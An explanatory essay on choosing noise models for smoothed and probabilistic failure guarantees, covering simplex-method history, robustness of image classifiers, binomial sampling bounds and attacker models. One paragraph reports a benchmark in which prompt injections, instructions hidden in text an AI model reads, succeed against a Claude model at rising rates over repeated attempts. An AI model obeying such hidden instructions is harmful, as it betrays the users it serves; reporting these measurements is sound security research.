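# Choosing a Perturbation Model for Guarantees About Learned Systems

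## What a smoothed guarantee says

A smoothed guarantee is an upper bound on how often a system fails when random noise disturbs its input. It holds for every starting input in a stated set, including the worst one. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the idea in 2001 as smoothed analysis, to explain why some algorithms run fast in practice even though mathematicians can construct inputs that make them very slow. Researchers have since applied similar reasoning to learned systems, meaning programs such as image classifiers and language models whose behaviour comes from training on data. These systems have a comparable problem, in that an image classifier can do well on nearly every photograph, yet someone who searches can usually find a tiny change to one of those photographs that makes it fail.

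### Worst case, average case and smoothed case

Any such bound starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, on which inputs, and how often. For a single input x, write F(x) = 1 if the output breaks the specification and F(x) = 0 if it does not. (For a system that answers partly at random, as many language models do, F(x) is the probability of a bad answer.) There are three common ways to boil F down to one number:

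worst case = maxₓ F(x)

average case = E[F(x)], where x comes from one distribution D

smoothed case = maxₓ E[F(x + σr)], where r comes from a noise distribution

Here E is the expectation, the average weighted by probability, and σ is the noise strength, which sets how far the noise moves an input. Manthey and Röglin, in *Smoothed Analysis*, describe the smoothed case as a game against an adversary, who picks a base input before the noise is added. The adversary cannot predict the noise, so its best choice is the base input with the highest average failure rate over the noise. The perturbation model is the rule that determines which changed inputs can result, and with what probability. When inputs are not lists of numbers, as with text, we also have to define what the plus sign means.

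### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are the points on a line from 0 to 1, and the system fails on exactly those between 0.70 and 0.71. The worst case is 1 because a failing input exists, and it would still be 1 if the failure region were a thousand times narrower. The average case under the uniform distribution is 0.01, the width of the region. Under a distribution restricted to the lower half of the line, it is 0. This illustrates Spielman and Teng's complaint in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* that an average-case bound under one distribution is little guide to performance under another.

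In the smoothed case, the noise shifts the base input by an amount drawn uniformly between −σ and +σ. To keep the arithmetic simple, inputs wrap around, so one pushed past 1 comes back in at 0. The noisy input is then uniform over a stretch of length 2σ, and the failure probability is the fraction of that stretch inside the failure region. The adversary does best by placing the stretch over the whole region, or inside it when σ is tiny. The smoothed value is therefore 0.01/(2σ), capped at 1.

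| Noise strength σ | Length of the stretch | Smoothed failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a single point | 1 (the worst case) |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 (the uniform average case) |

At σ = 0.5, the noise spreads every base input over the whole line, so the adversary's choice no longer matters. The average case at this end of the table is the average under the noise. *Smoothed Analysis of Local Search* (Roughgarden, 2017) makes the same point for the general definition. This average may differ from the one users experience. If all real inputs came from the lower half of the line, their failure rate would be 0, but the smoothed value would stay above 0 at every σ.

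The worst base input need not itself be a failure. At σ = 0.05, an input at 0.67 already has the full 10% failure probability because the whole failure region is within its reach. The arrangement of failures within that reach doesn't matter either. Ten slivers of width 0.001, scattered between 0.66 and 0.75, would give the same worst-case probability of 10% as one region of width 0.01. The probability does depend on the shape of the noise, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives about 8%.

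A failure region of width 0.2, however, leaves the smoothed value at 1 when σ = 0.05, since the adversary can put the entire stretch of perturbed inputs inside it. Small noise therefore dilutes brittle failures but not broad ones. Roughgarden notes that nearly all the great successes of smoothed analysis concern running time, and that when the measure is the quality of an algorithm's answer, bad inputs tend to stay bad after a small perturbation. Learned systems usually fail in the quality of their answers. Whether smoothing helps there depends on how large the failure regions are, which has to be measured.

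### Where the idea came from

Spielman and Teng wanted to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice. The method, in use since the late 1940s, solves linear programs, which ask for the largest value of a weighted sum under a list of linear constraints. An example is finding the most profitable production plan given limited labour and materials. The permitted plans form a many-sided solid, and if there is a best plan, one can be found at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. Bach and Huiberts (2025) recount in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that the number of steps in practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner, theorists have built linear programs that force exponentially many steps. Average-case proofs from the 1970s and 1980s gave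 much lower step counts, but for random programs that lack the structure of real ones.

Spielman and Teng's theorem uses the smoothed formula with the number of steps in place of F. If a little independent Gaussian noise is added to the numbers in any linear program's constraints, the expected number of steps for one version of the simplex method is at most a polynomial in the size of the program and 1/σ. The method is slow on some programs, but it is fast on almost all programs close to them.

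The proof uses the solid's shadow on a plane. This version of the simplex method follows the shadow's outline, so the number of corners limits the number of steps. The turns at the corners of a closed outline add up to one full circle, so an outline with very many corners must have many that are nearly flat, and noise makes those rare. The original bound was of order n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰ for n constraints, d variables and noise level σ. Bach and Huiberts have since reduced the dependence on noise to 1/√σ and proved that no simplex method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Critics also object to the choice of noise, mainly because it overwrites the zeros that give real linear programs their structure.

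### Robustness of learned systems

Take a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, and a change δ to the input. Adversarial robustness at x within a budget γ means that

f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most γ.

A worst-case guarantee fails on an input if even one perturbation δ breaks it. The usual score for a dataset is the share of inputs where the guarantee holds. Researchers mostly estimate this share by running attacks, which search for a harmful δ, so the reported score can be too high if an attack misses one.

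Probabilistic robustness at x replaces "every" with a probability:

PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) = y], where δ comes from a stated distribution.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) defines the same quantity in terms of failure, as the probability that the system violates a given property on an input drawn from a declared distribution. A probability of exactly zero corresponds to what formal verification tries to prove. A probability above zero measures how likely failure is, whereas verification would report only that a counterexample exists. The paper's motivating example is an autonomous vehicle whose object classifier will almost certainly never be perfectly robust, but whose manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe to deploy. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) adds that, without an attacker,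 nearby inputs are not all equally likely, and a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable. This argument does not apply to attacks, because an attacker has no reason to draw δ at random.

The term has more than one definition. Mangal and colleagues draw pairs of inputs from the real-world distribution and require that close pairs mostly get close outputs, so their definition covers the whole input space. Webb and colleagues define it around a single input, and this is the version in current use. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) adopt it in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, with Gaussian noise around the clean image. The noise is Gaussian because they measure distance by the squared Euclidean norm. With the sum of absolute differences, the same construction would have given Laplace noise, which has heavier tails.

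One can score a model on a dataset by averaging PR(x). *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), which itself draws the parallel with smoothed analysis, instead sets a tolerance ρ and counts an input as a failure if more than a fraction ρ of the noise leads to a wrong answer. Both scores average over base inputs, whereas a smoothed guarantee takes the maximum over them, which makes it much more demanding.

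*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how far apart these quantities can be. It tested an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.85% of the test images correctly, but strong attacks cut that to 0%. Under uniform random noise of radius 0.03, it kept the right answer with an average probability of 97.64% on the images it had originally classified correctly, or about 92.6% if the other images count as failures. So at this noise strength, the failures that attacks find lie close to practically every image but usually take up little of the space around it.

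The average failure rate is 2.4%, but the failures are spread unevenly across images. For about 5% of the images that the network initially got right, the same noise produced a wrong answer more than 10% of the time, and for about 10% of them, more than 1% of the time. A smoothed guarantee over just these test images could therefore not go below a 10% failure rate.

### Bounding the failure probability by sampling

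Nobody can compute the integral of Webb and colleagues exactly for a large network, but one can draw noisy inputs, run the system on each and count failures. Let p be the true failure probability, and suppose n independent draws produce k failures. The exact binomial upper bound on p, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the value at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α, and its confidence level is 1 − α. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives the bound by testing each candidate value of p and rejecting those that make k or fewer failures too unlikely.

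With no failures the calculation takes one line. The probability of n clean draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure probability p is close to 3/n after n independent draws without a failure. For 3,000 draws, the bound is 0.0998%. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise it to roughly 0.16%. The 95% means that if one repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would fall below the true p in at most 5% of the repetitions.

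Small samples give only weak bounds. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the same formula for medical trials and warn against assuming a treatment is harmless because nobody in a small trial was harmed. If none of seven patients loses hearing, the result rules out, at 90% confidence, only rates of hearing loss above about 28%. Bounding a very low rate therefore takes many samples, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure. Webb and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by splitting a rare failure into a chain of more common events and multiplying their estimated probabilities. However, their later samples depend on earlier ones, so the exact binomial bound does not apply to the result.

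Sampling around one base input also does not bound the maximum in the smoothed formula. On the line above, with σ = 0.05, a tester who starts from 0.20 will never see a failure. After 3,000 draws the tester has a valid bound of 0.1% for that base input, while a base input at 0.70 fails one time in ten. For a finite list of base inputs, the tester can require more confidence for each. To cover 100 of them at 95% confidence overall, 99.95% confidence for each is enough, and a 0.1% bound at that level takes about 7,600 draws per input without a failure. Drawing a fresh base input at random every time takes fewer draws, but it bounds only the average failure rate over the dataset. A continuous set of base inputs needs a mathematical argument that links neighbouring inputs. Randomized smoothing, which returns a model's most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, provides one for certain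 kinds of noise.

However many draws are taken, the bound applies only to the distribution they came from. Scholz defines p as the risk in future operation under the same set of conditions, so if the conditions change, the count has to start again. On PRBench, when Zhang and colleagues increased the radius to 0.12, the ordinarily trained network's average probabilistic robustness fell from 97.64% to 47.07% under uniform noise. At that radius, it was 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise. No number of failure-free draws at radius 0.03 would have bounded the failure rate in any of these three tests.

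## Deciding what the noise stands for

A failure rate under noise describes a deployed system only if something in deployment produces that noise. The first decision is therefore which real process the noise represents. Gaussian noise on a photograph might represent the electronics of a camera, the limited control of someone pasting a sticker on a road sign, or a line of code that adds random numbers before the classifier runs. The smoothed guarantee has the same formula in each case but holds under different conditions.

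### Three roles for noise

Some noise comes from the world, as when a sensor misreads or a person mistypes. The base input is then what the system would have received without the disturbance. The guarantee holds in deployment if real disturbances follow the stated distribution around every base input it covers. Checking only some inputs can mislead, because disturbances often depend on the input. A camera's noise, for example, is larger relative to the signal in dim light, so an engineer who measures it only at noon will underestimate its effect at dusk.

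Noise can also represent a person's limited control over the inputs they choose. Someone who wears a printed mask to fool a face-recognition camera cannot fully control the lighting, the angle or the printed colours. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's interview *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman passes on Teng's image of a person trying to build a bad example while wearing boxing gloves. The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot buy a better printer, see the noise before choosing an input, or freely discard unlucky results. An attacker who uploads a file controls every digit in it, so σ is 0 and the smoothed value is the worst case.

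The exception is a system that adds noise itself after the file arrives, as randomized smoothing does. The operator wrote the code that draws the noise, so nobody has to estimate its distribution. The guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the file, provided that the system draws fresh noise for every query, the attacker cannot predict the draws, and no route to the model bypasses them. However, the guarantee applies to the system with the noise included, and that system's answers may be worse. People asked Spielman and Teng early on whether one could solve linear programs faster by perturbing them first. In the interview, Spielman says no, because a small perturbation changes the solution a lot on the bad instances.

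The noise's role also determines which mistakes about σ are dangerous. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and an attacker may pick any base input. Noise with a large σ is equivalent to noise with a smaller σ plus an independent random shift. That shift replaces the attacker's chosen base input with a random one, which on average cannot be worse for the system than the attacker's best choice. The highest smoothed failure probability the attacker can achieve therefore never rises as σ grows. Overestimating σ can make the guarantee look better than it is, so it is safer to underestimate it.

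With noise from the world and ordinary base inputs, it is often the other way round. Take the line from the previous section, where the system fails between 0.70 and 0.71, and suppose that all real inputs lie in the lower half. Uniform noise with σ = 0.1 never reaches the failure region. With σ = 0.21, an input at 0.50 fails 2.4% of the time. An engineer who assumed 0.1 when the truth was 0.21 would have promised a failure rate of zero. (The rate does fall again at still larger σ, as the noise spreads the inputs more thinly.)

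### What retries do

Smoothed guarantees bound the failure probability of a single noisy input, and an attacker can often send more than one. If each attempt draws fresh noise and fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% after ten attempts, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. If 0.1% is a true bound for every base input, the attacker cannot exceed these figures by changing the base input between attempts. To keep the total risk over 1,000 attempts below 1%, the bound on a single attempt has to be about one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need roughly 300,000 draws without a failure to establish this bound for one base input.

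The same arithmetic applies to noise from the world, but the result means something different. A system that handles 1,000 requests a day at a failure rate of 0.1% will fail once a day on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one failure does. An attacker who tries 1,000 times, by contrast, can discard the failed attempts and use the one that succeeds.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI model reads. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% and 99%.

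One likely reason for the gap is that some targets are much harder than others. If attacks never succeeded on half of the targets and succeeded 9.4% of the time on the other half, the average success rate per attempt would still be 4.7%, but the share of targets broken would be 31% after ten attempts and 50% after 100. Any such mixture makes this share grow more slowly than it would if all targets were equally hard. The owner of a weak target doesn't benefit, because each new attempt on it still succeeds at the higher rate. The mixture also doesn't improve a smoothed guarantee, which already refers to the worst base input.

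The formula holds only if the noise is drawn fresh for each submission. If a system computes its noise from a fixed seed, resubmitting the same file gives the same result, but an attacker can search for a file that fails under that draw. The base input then depends on the noise, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Chance and arbitrary decisions

In a follow-up to their simplex work, Spielman and Teng argue that chance and arbitrary decisions shape the inputs that algorithms receive in practice. These influences go beyond measurement error to include economic and managerial constraints, and the chain of accidents that leads someone to consider a particular problem.

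Their example is a bridge design that an engineer might feed to an algorithm. The ground under the bridge and the roads at either end fix part of the design. A government committee picks the architect, which amounts to drawing from a probability distribution over architects. The same architect would design different bridges at different points in a career, and local politicians then alter the plans to steer contracts to people they favour.

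The worst case, the average case and the smoothed case differ in how much of this process they treat as random. The average case treats all of it as random and averages over the resulting bridges. The worst case considers only finished bridges and takes the worst one. The smoothed case takes the worst combination of choices up to some point in the process and averages over everything that happens afterwards. In the smoothed formula, the base input represents what has already been decided, and the noise represents what is still open.

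This explains well why a maximum followed by an average might suit real inputs, but it is a weaker argument for Gaussian noise. A politician who moves a contract to a different steel supplier changes many numbers together, while Gaussian noise changes each number independently. Spielman and Teng concede that no mathematical model will capture such influences precisely, but they hope to capture the spirit of these influences and then reason by analogy. They also note that some perturbations are unacceptable, such as one that leaves the bridge unable to carry a 20-ton truck, and propose restricting the noise so that it preserves the important properties of the input.

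### The critique from linear programming

Linear programming is a good test of how far the analogy holds, because people have solved real linear programs for decades and know a good deal about them. In October 2025, several researchers who study the simplex method argued that the noise in smoothed analysis does not resemble anything in those programs. They made three main objections, each of which weakens a different reading of the noise.

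The first objection concerns zeros. In real linear programs, fewer than 1% of the constraint coefficients are non-zero. A zero usually represents a fact, such as that a factory's chairs use no glass. Gaussian noise makes every zero coefficient non-zero with probability one, so after the perturbation every product uses a little of every resource. Real programs don't come about that way, so the objection counts against the reading in which noise represents the accidents of how an input came about. Spielman and Teng saw part of the problem and mention that it would be natural to keep zero entries at zero, but their simplex theorem perturbs all of the entries.

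Another interpretation is that the noise represents measurement error. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum interview, Spielman speaks of imprecision in the low-order digits of the data. But the theoretical guarantee weakens as the data become more precise. Under Bach and Huiberts's 1/√σ bound, reducing the noise by a factor of 100 makes the guarantee ten times worse. If measurement error were what made the simplex method fast, more careful measurement should make it slower. Yet people who build linear programs want precise data, and the software they use is designed to preserve precision.

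Even when the noise is small, the perturbed program is not as good as the original, because real constraints break under independent changes of even one part in 10,000. For example, a rule that whatever enters a warehouse must also leave it has coefficients of exactly 1 and −1. If each coefficient shifts by its own random amount, the rule can let more goods leave than entered. Small errors also add up. In a constraint over 10,000 variables that each equal about 1, independent noise of 0.0001 per coefficient moves the total by about 0.01, while linear programming software commonly accepts a violation of only about 0.000001.

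More broadly, the critics complain that nobody agrees on what, if anything, a perturbed constraint matrix represents. Their alternative, by-the-book analysis, starts instead with observations of how an algorithm and its inputs behave in practice. Researchers then choose mathematical assumptions that match those observations, prove what they can, and check the assumptions against the observations again.

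For the simplex method, the critics read the source code of two open-source solvers, HiGHS and Glop, and the manuals of two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK, and spoke with the developers. They found that solvers add noise themselves. Gurobi and MOSEK deliberately perturb the problem in all their simplex codes, initially by an amount proportional to the permitted constraint violation. The critics' model similarly adds noise by randomly loosening the limits on the constraints, but it leaves the coefficients unchanged, so zero coefficients stay zero. With this noise, they proved a polynomial bound on the expected number of steps. The bound depends on the average width of the set of feasible solutions, which can be estimated for a given program. They measured this width on two standard collections. Most of the programs they could measure in the newer collection were narrower than a unit cube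 of the same dimension, while those in the older one were often much wider.

The critics list several gaps in their own result. Their proof assumes noise with a particular exponential shape, whereas the solvers they examined draw it uniformly from an interval. It also assumes a rule for choosing the next corner that practitioners consider inefficient. Read literally, the bound suggests that a hundredfold change in the permitted violation could change the running time tenfold, but nobody has reported such an effect. The critics also replaced one of their assumptions midway because a different one made the proof work better, though they then checked the replacement against data. Choosing a noise model from measurements still takes judgement, but other people can check the choice against the measurements.

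Smoothed analysis still explains why the famous slow examples do not arise in practice. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, describe these examples as brittle. Even with few variables, the simplex method is as slow on them as the theory predicts only if a programmer handles rounding errors with great care. With more variables, the limited accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic makes reproducing the predicted slowness impossible.

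Brittleness depends on where the bad inputs lie, so it can be established without explaining where noise comes from. A classifier's failures may be brittle too, which is useful to know, but predicting how often the classifier will fail in use also requires showing that its inputs arrive with that noise.

### What the attacker can actually do

If the noise represents the changes an attacker can make, choosing it requires a description of the attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that such descriptions were mostly missing from research on defending classifiers. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it by up to a fixed amount. Many justified the limit by saying that people must not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where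 an attacker would have to meet this requirement and could not find a convincing one.

The attackers they do describe have other constraints. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because viewers will put up with it. A spammer writes a message from scratch and only needs it to deliver the advertisement. Malware has to keep working, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The re-filmed match and the phone involve a camera, so those attackers face at least some physical noise, while spam and malware arrive exactly as written.

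Even where physical noise exists, it may not be the threat that matters. Researchers often motivate their work with subtle changes to a stop sign that would fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A guarantee about Gaussian noise on the pixels of an upright sign does not cover either attack.

Gilmer and colleagues also want researchers to specify what the attacker knows, where the attacker starts from, who moves first and how many tries there are. The order of moves directly affects the choice of noise. If attackers choose a method without regard to the defender's model, that method defines a distribution of inputs, which the defender can estimate from samples. Last month's spam, for example, is a good perturbation model until the spammers adapt. Once they choose inputs based on the model's outputs, there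 is no fixed distribution to estimate.

The number of tries matters because an attack need not involve any perturbation. In the "test set attack" described by Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. The CIFAR-10 network from the previous section misclassifies 5.15% of unmodified test images, so an attacker who submits 20 random images has about a 65% chance of at least one error. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks of the kind it was designed to resist. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit readable, and the median number of tries needed to cause an error was six. If the tries were independent and equally likely to work, each would have around an 11% chance of success. The lines were also random noise, but of a form the defence had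 not been designed for. Limits on tries can still be realistic. The paper gives the example of a social media site that might ban someone after one prohibited upload.

In the paper, Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors' view that a classifier with more errors should be easier to attack. He argues that, for security, the volume of errors often matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. A simple attack can compute a specific point near an input that the classifier will very probably get wrong, even though a single point has no volume. Random noise would almost never land on that point, which fits the gap between noise and attacks in the PRBench results.

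Goodfellow would weight performance with and without an attacker by how often each situation occurs. In a comparison he cites, one defended image model was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed type were present at least 7.1% of the time. The same approach works for a system that faces both accidents and attacks. The engineer needs a failure rate for each and an estimate of the share of attacks, because a single σ probably won't cover both.

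### Estimating noise from repeats and logs

For noise that the world adds, the most direct evidence is repetition. Photograph the same scene several times without touching anything, or have several people type the same sentence, and the differences between the results are samples of the noise. For a numerical reading, take k objects and measure each one m times. Write xᵢⱼ for reading j of object i, and x̄ᵢ for the average of that object's readings. The estimate of the noise variance is then

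s² = Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)² / (k(m − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the readings. The divisor is k(m − 1) because each object's average comes from the same readings and so sits slightly too close to them. With 100 scenes and three photographs of each, the divisor is 200. If the noise is Gaussian and independent between photographs, s will typically be within about 5% of the true σ at a given pixel.

A perturbation model needs more than a single number. The engineer should check whether the spread depends on the object, whether errors in neighbouring readings are correlated, and whether large errors are more common than in a Gaussian, where about 0.27% exceed three standard deviations. If the Gaussian fits badly, one option is to reuse the recorded differences as the noise. If several shapes fit the data about equally well, the guarantee can cover a family of distributions.

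Repeated measurements reveal only what varies between them. Photographs taken in one afternoon with one camera don't show the effects of a dirty lens, a different camera or winter conditions, so the repeats should span the devices, places and dates that the guarantee is meant to cover. An error that is the same every time, such as a slight tilt in the camera's mounting, will not show up without an independent reference.

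Logs can replace an experiment when the system is already running. A search engine's logs contain many queries that the same user retyped a few seconds later with one letter changed, and these pairs show which slips people make and how often. The pairs leave out slips that users didn't notice or bother to fix, so an engineer should also have people check a random sample of uncorrected queries. Errors cluster by user, so a million keystrokes from 50 people provide less information about the next user than a million independent keystrokes would. The engineer should therefore estimate uncertainty from the differences between users rather than between keystrokes.

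If the noise stands for an attacker's limited control over the input, an experiment can measure it by having skilled people with good equipment try to produce the same input many times. The useful figure is the smallest spread anyone achieves, reduced further to allow for better tools later. Noise the system injects needs no estimate, but someone should confirm from the running code that it draws fresh, unpredictable numbers on every query.

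An estimate should be checked before use by comparing how often the system fails on real and simulated repeats. The real ones are repeats set aside for the test and used as recorded. The simulated ones come from averaging the remaining repeats of each object, which gives a cleaner base input, and then adding simulated noise. Starting from a single recorded reading would count the noise twice and inflate its standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4. If the system fails on 2% of the real repeats and 0.5% of the simulated ones, and chance cannot explain the gap, the noise model is missing something that affects the failure rate.

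## Checking that the noise leaves the right answer unchanged

Realistic noise can change the right answer along with the input. Spielman and Teng encountered this problem when they moved from linear programs to graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. A clique is a group of points in which every pair is joined by an edge. Suppose a program has to decide whether a graph contains a clique of at least a tenth of its points. The obvious noise flips each pair independently with probability σ, deleting the edge if the pair has one and adding an edge if it doesn't.

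A clique of 100 points has 4,950 edges. At σ = 0.01, the probability that all of them survive is 0.99⁴⁹⁵⁰, less than one in a billion billion. New cliques can form by chance, but in a large enough graph they are far too small to qualify. A program that always answers "no" would therefore have a smoothed failure rate close to zero. As Spielman and Teng conclude, studying clique algorithms under this noise is pointless.

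### Noise that keeps a property

Their remedy is to condition the noise on keeping the property in question. Write g for the base graph, G for its noisy version and Q for the property, here whether a large clique exists. Noisy graphs with Q(G) ≠ Q(g) get probability zero, and each of the others gets

P[G] / P[Q(G) = Q(g)],

which is its old probability scaled up so that the total is 1 again. The smoothed failure probability of an algorithm A becomes

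max over g of P[A is wrong on G | Q(G) = Q(g)].

In principle, one can sample from this distribution by drawing noisy graphs and discarding those whose property has changed. With the clique above, almost every draw would be discarded, and checking for a large clique is itself a hard problem. Spielman and Teng advise readers not to let the difficulty of sampling distract them. That advice is reasonable for a theorem, but a tester who bounds failure rates by sampling must be able to draw from the distribution.

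The conditioned noise can still make a hard problem easier. Spielman and Teng give a clique algorithm that examines only a random sample of points, whose size doesn't depend on the size of the graph. On large graphs, it fails with probability at most about a quarter. If an equally fast algorithm existed for the worst case, randomized programs could quickly solve every problem in NP, including many thought to be intractable.

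However, conditioning also limits what the noise can disrupt. To keep a clique of 100 points, the noise must leave its 4,950 edges unchanged, so it cannot disrupt anything the adversary has built there. Spielman and Teng remark that each additional property the noise preserves moves the measure closer to the worst case. They don't prove this, but it clearly holds in the limit, where noise that preserves every property changes nothing and the measure is the worst case.

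### Certified digits that people read differently

Guarantees for classifiers usually compare a system's answers before and after a change to the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), for example, requires the prediction to stay the same for every allowed change. This measures correctness only if the changes are answer-preserving, meaning that they don't alter the correct answer. Otherwise, a system that was right before the change can get credit for keeping an answer that is now wrong and lose credit for switching to the correct one.

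Stability alone is easy to achieve. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable and useless. Their less extreme example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether it is darker or lighter than mid-grey. Most small changes then have no effect, but an image that people read as a 1 can become identical to one they read as a 4.

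Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this happens with a real certificate. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One published model came with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, its answer was correct and would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. Changes that large can turn black into 0.4 and white into 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast.

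The researchers tried to change the digit that people saw while staying within the limit. Their program rotated, shifted and resized images of other digits to find a close match to the original, then altered the original to look more like that match. It produced 100 images. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

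By this measure, 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. The certified model kept the original label on 96% of the automated images, as a stable model should. But it agreed with the human labellers on only 60% of them (63% in the paper's detailed results) and on 12% of the handmade images, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but many of the changes it covered also changed the right answer.

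Training for stability made this problem worse. In another test, which limited how many pixels could be altered, an ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of the alterations that had changed people's answer, while five defended models agreed on between 27% and 58%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this partly to how clean MNIST is. Its digits are centred and straightened, so a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helps to predict the label and is hard to disturb, even though it doesn't define any digit. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped somewhat. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, as of 2023 no method had improved resistance to alterations that change the right answer while keeping robustness to ordinary perturbations.

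These results concern the worst change within a limit, but random noise of the same size may be harmless. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of at most 16/255 per pixel that makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, whereas a random change of that size doesn't alter what a viewer recognizes. Their objection therefore applies less to a smoothed guarantee than to a worst-case certificate, if the noise is weak enough and the base inputs clear enough.

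A guarantee that covers every base input also covers a digit drawn halfway between a 3 and an 8. If half of its noisy versions look like a 3 and half like an 8, a system that reads every version correctly will still disagree with the base label half the time, so its smoothed failure probability will be 50% under any specification that requires that label. Either the stated set has to exclude such inputs, or the specification has to judge each noisy input by its own right answer.

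### Why no formula can draw the line

A distance measure that allows only changes people consider small would be hard to build. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every input x, every other input with the same label is closer to x than any input with a different label. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Given an aligned distance, we can build a classifier by storing one example of each digit and giving any new image the label of the nearest example. The stored example of the correct digit must be the nearest, so this classifier never makes a mistake. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance that is 0 between two images if the classifier assigns them the same label and 1 otherwise.

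The same reasoning applies to the remedy for graphs. A program that could always tell whether a change, however large, had preserved the right answer could also classify new images. It would treat a new image as a changed version of each stored digit in turn and check which digit's answer had been preserved. So conditioning noise exactly on keeping the right answer, for arbitrary inputs and changes, requires first solving the task that the learned system is supposed to perform.

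The lemma doesn't rule out safe noise, because alignment is a far stronger condition than a perturbation model needs. Under an aligned distance, a neat 7 must be closer to every scrawled, tilted or crossed 7 than to any 1. Weak noise only has to keep the right answer the same around the base inputs that the guarantee covers, and an unaligned distance can be good enough for that. But the distance to the nearest change of answer varies from input to input, and no simple formula gives it. Whoever picks σ has to check its effect on the actual inputs, using right answers from people or another trusted source.

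### The defence of small changes

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certificates for norm-bounded changes, which keep a simple measure of size, such as the largest change to any pixel, below a limit. They regard stability under small changes as a minimum requirement, because a classifier that gives a different answer after a change nobody can see is defective, even if attackers can also make other kinds of changes. The methods also extend to some changes that aren't small in pixel terms, such as rotations, for which researchers can limit the angle.

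Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can specify similarity of meaning formally enough to certify it. One could use a second model to check whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both models at once, which would make the certificate unsound. Their argument is consistent with the lemma. Tramèr and colleagues take the impossibility to mean that norm-bounded robustness is a poor target, while Mangal and colleagues conclude that it is the one researchers can certify.

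The minimum-requirement argument works where the changes are invisible, and Mangal and colleagues accept that a model's answer shouldn't stay fixed when a change alters the meaning. But their main theorem assumes that no change within the limit alters the meaning. It states that accuracy under any attack within the limit is at least the verified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right with a certificate. The proof replaces the right answer for the changed input with the right answer for the original, and that step fails on 88% of the handmade digits.

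They call the assumption mild, partly because differently labelled inputs in real datasets tend to lie well apart. But this doesn't show that images in the gap between them keep their label. MNIST contains few digits halfway between a 3 and a 5, but Tramèr and colleagues were able to produce them. They also found that training models to resist changes even smaller than 0.1 made them worse at recognizing when the digit had really changed, so even a modest minimum can do harm.

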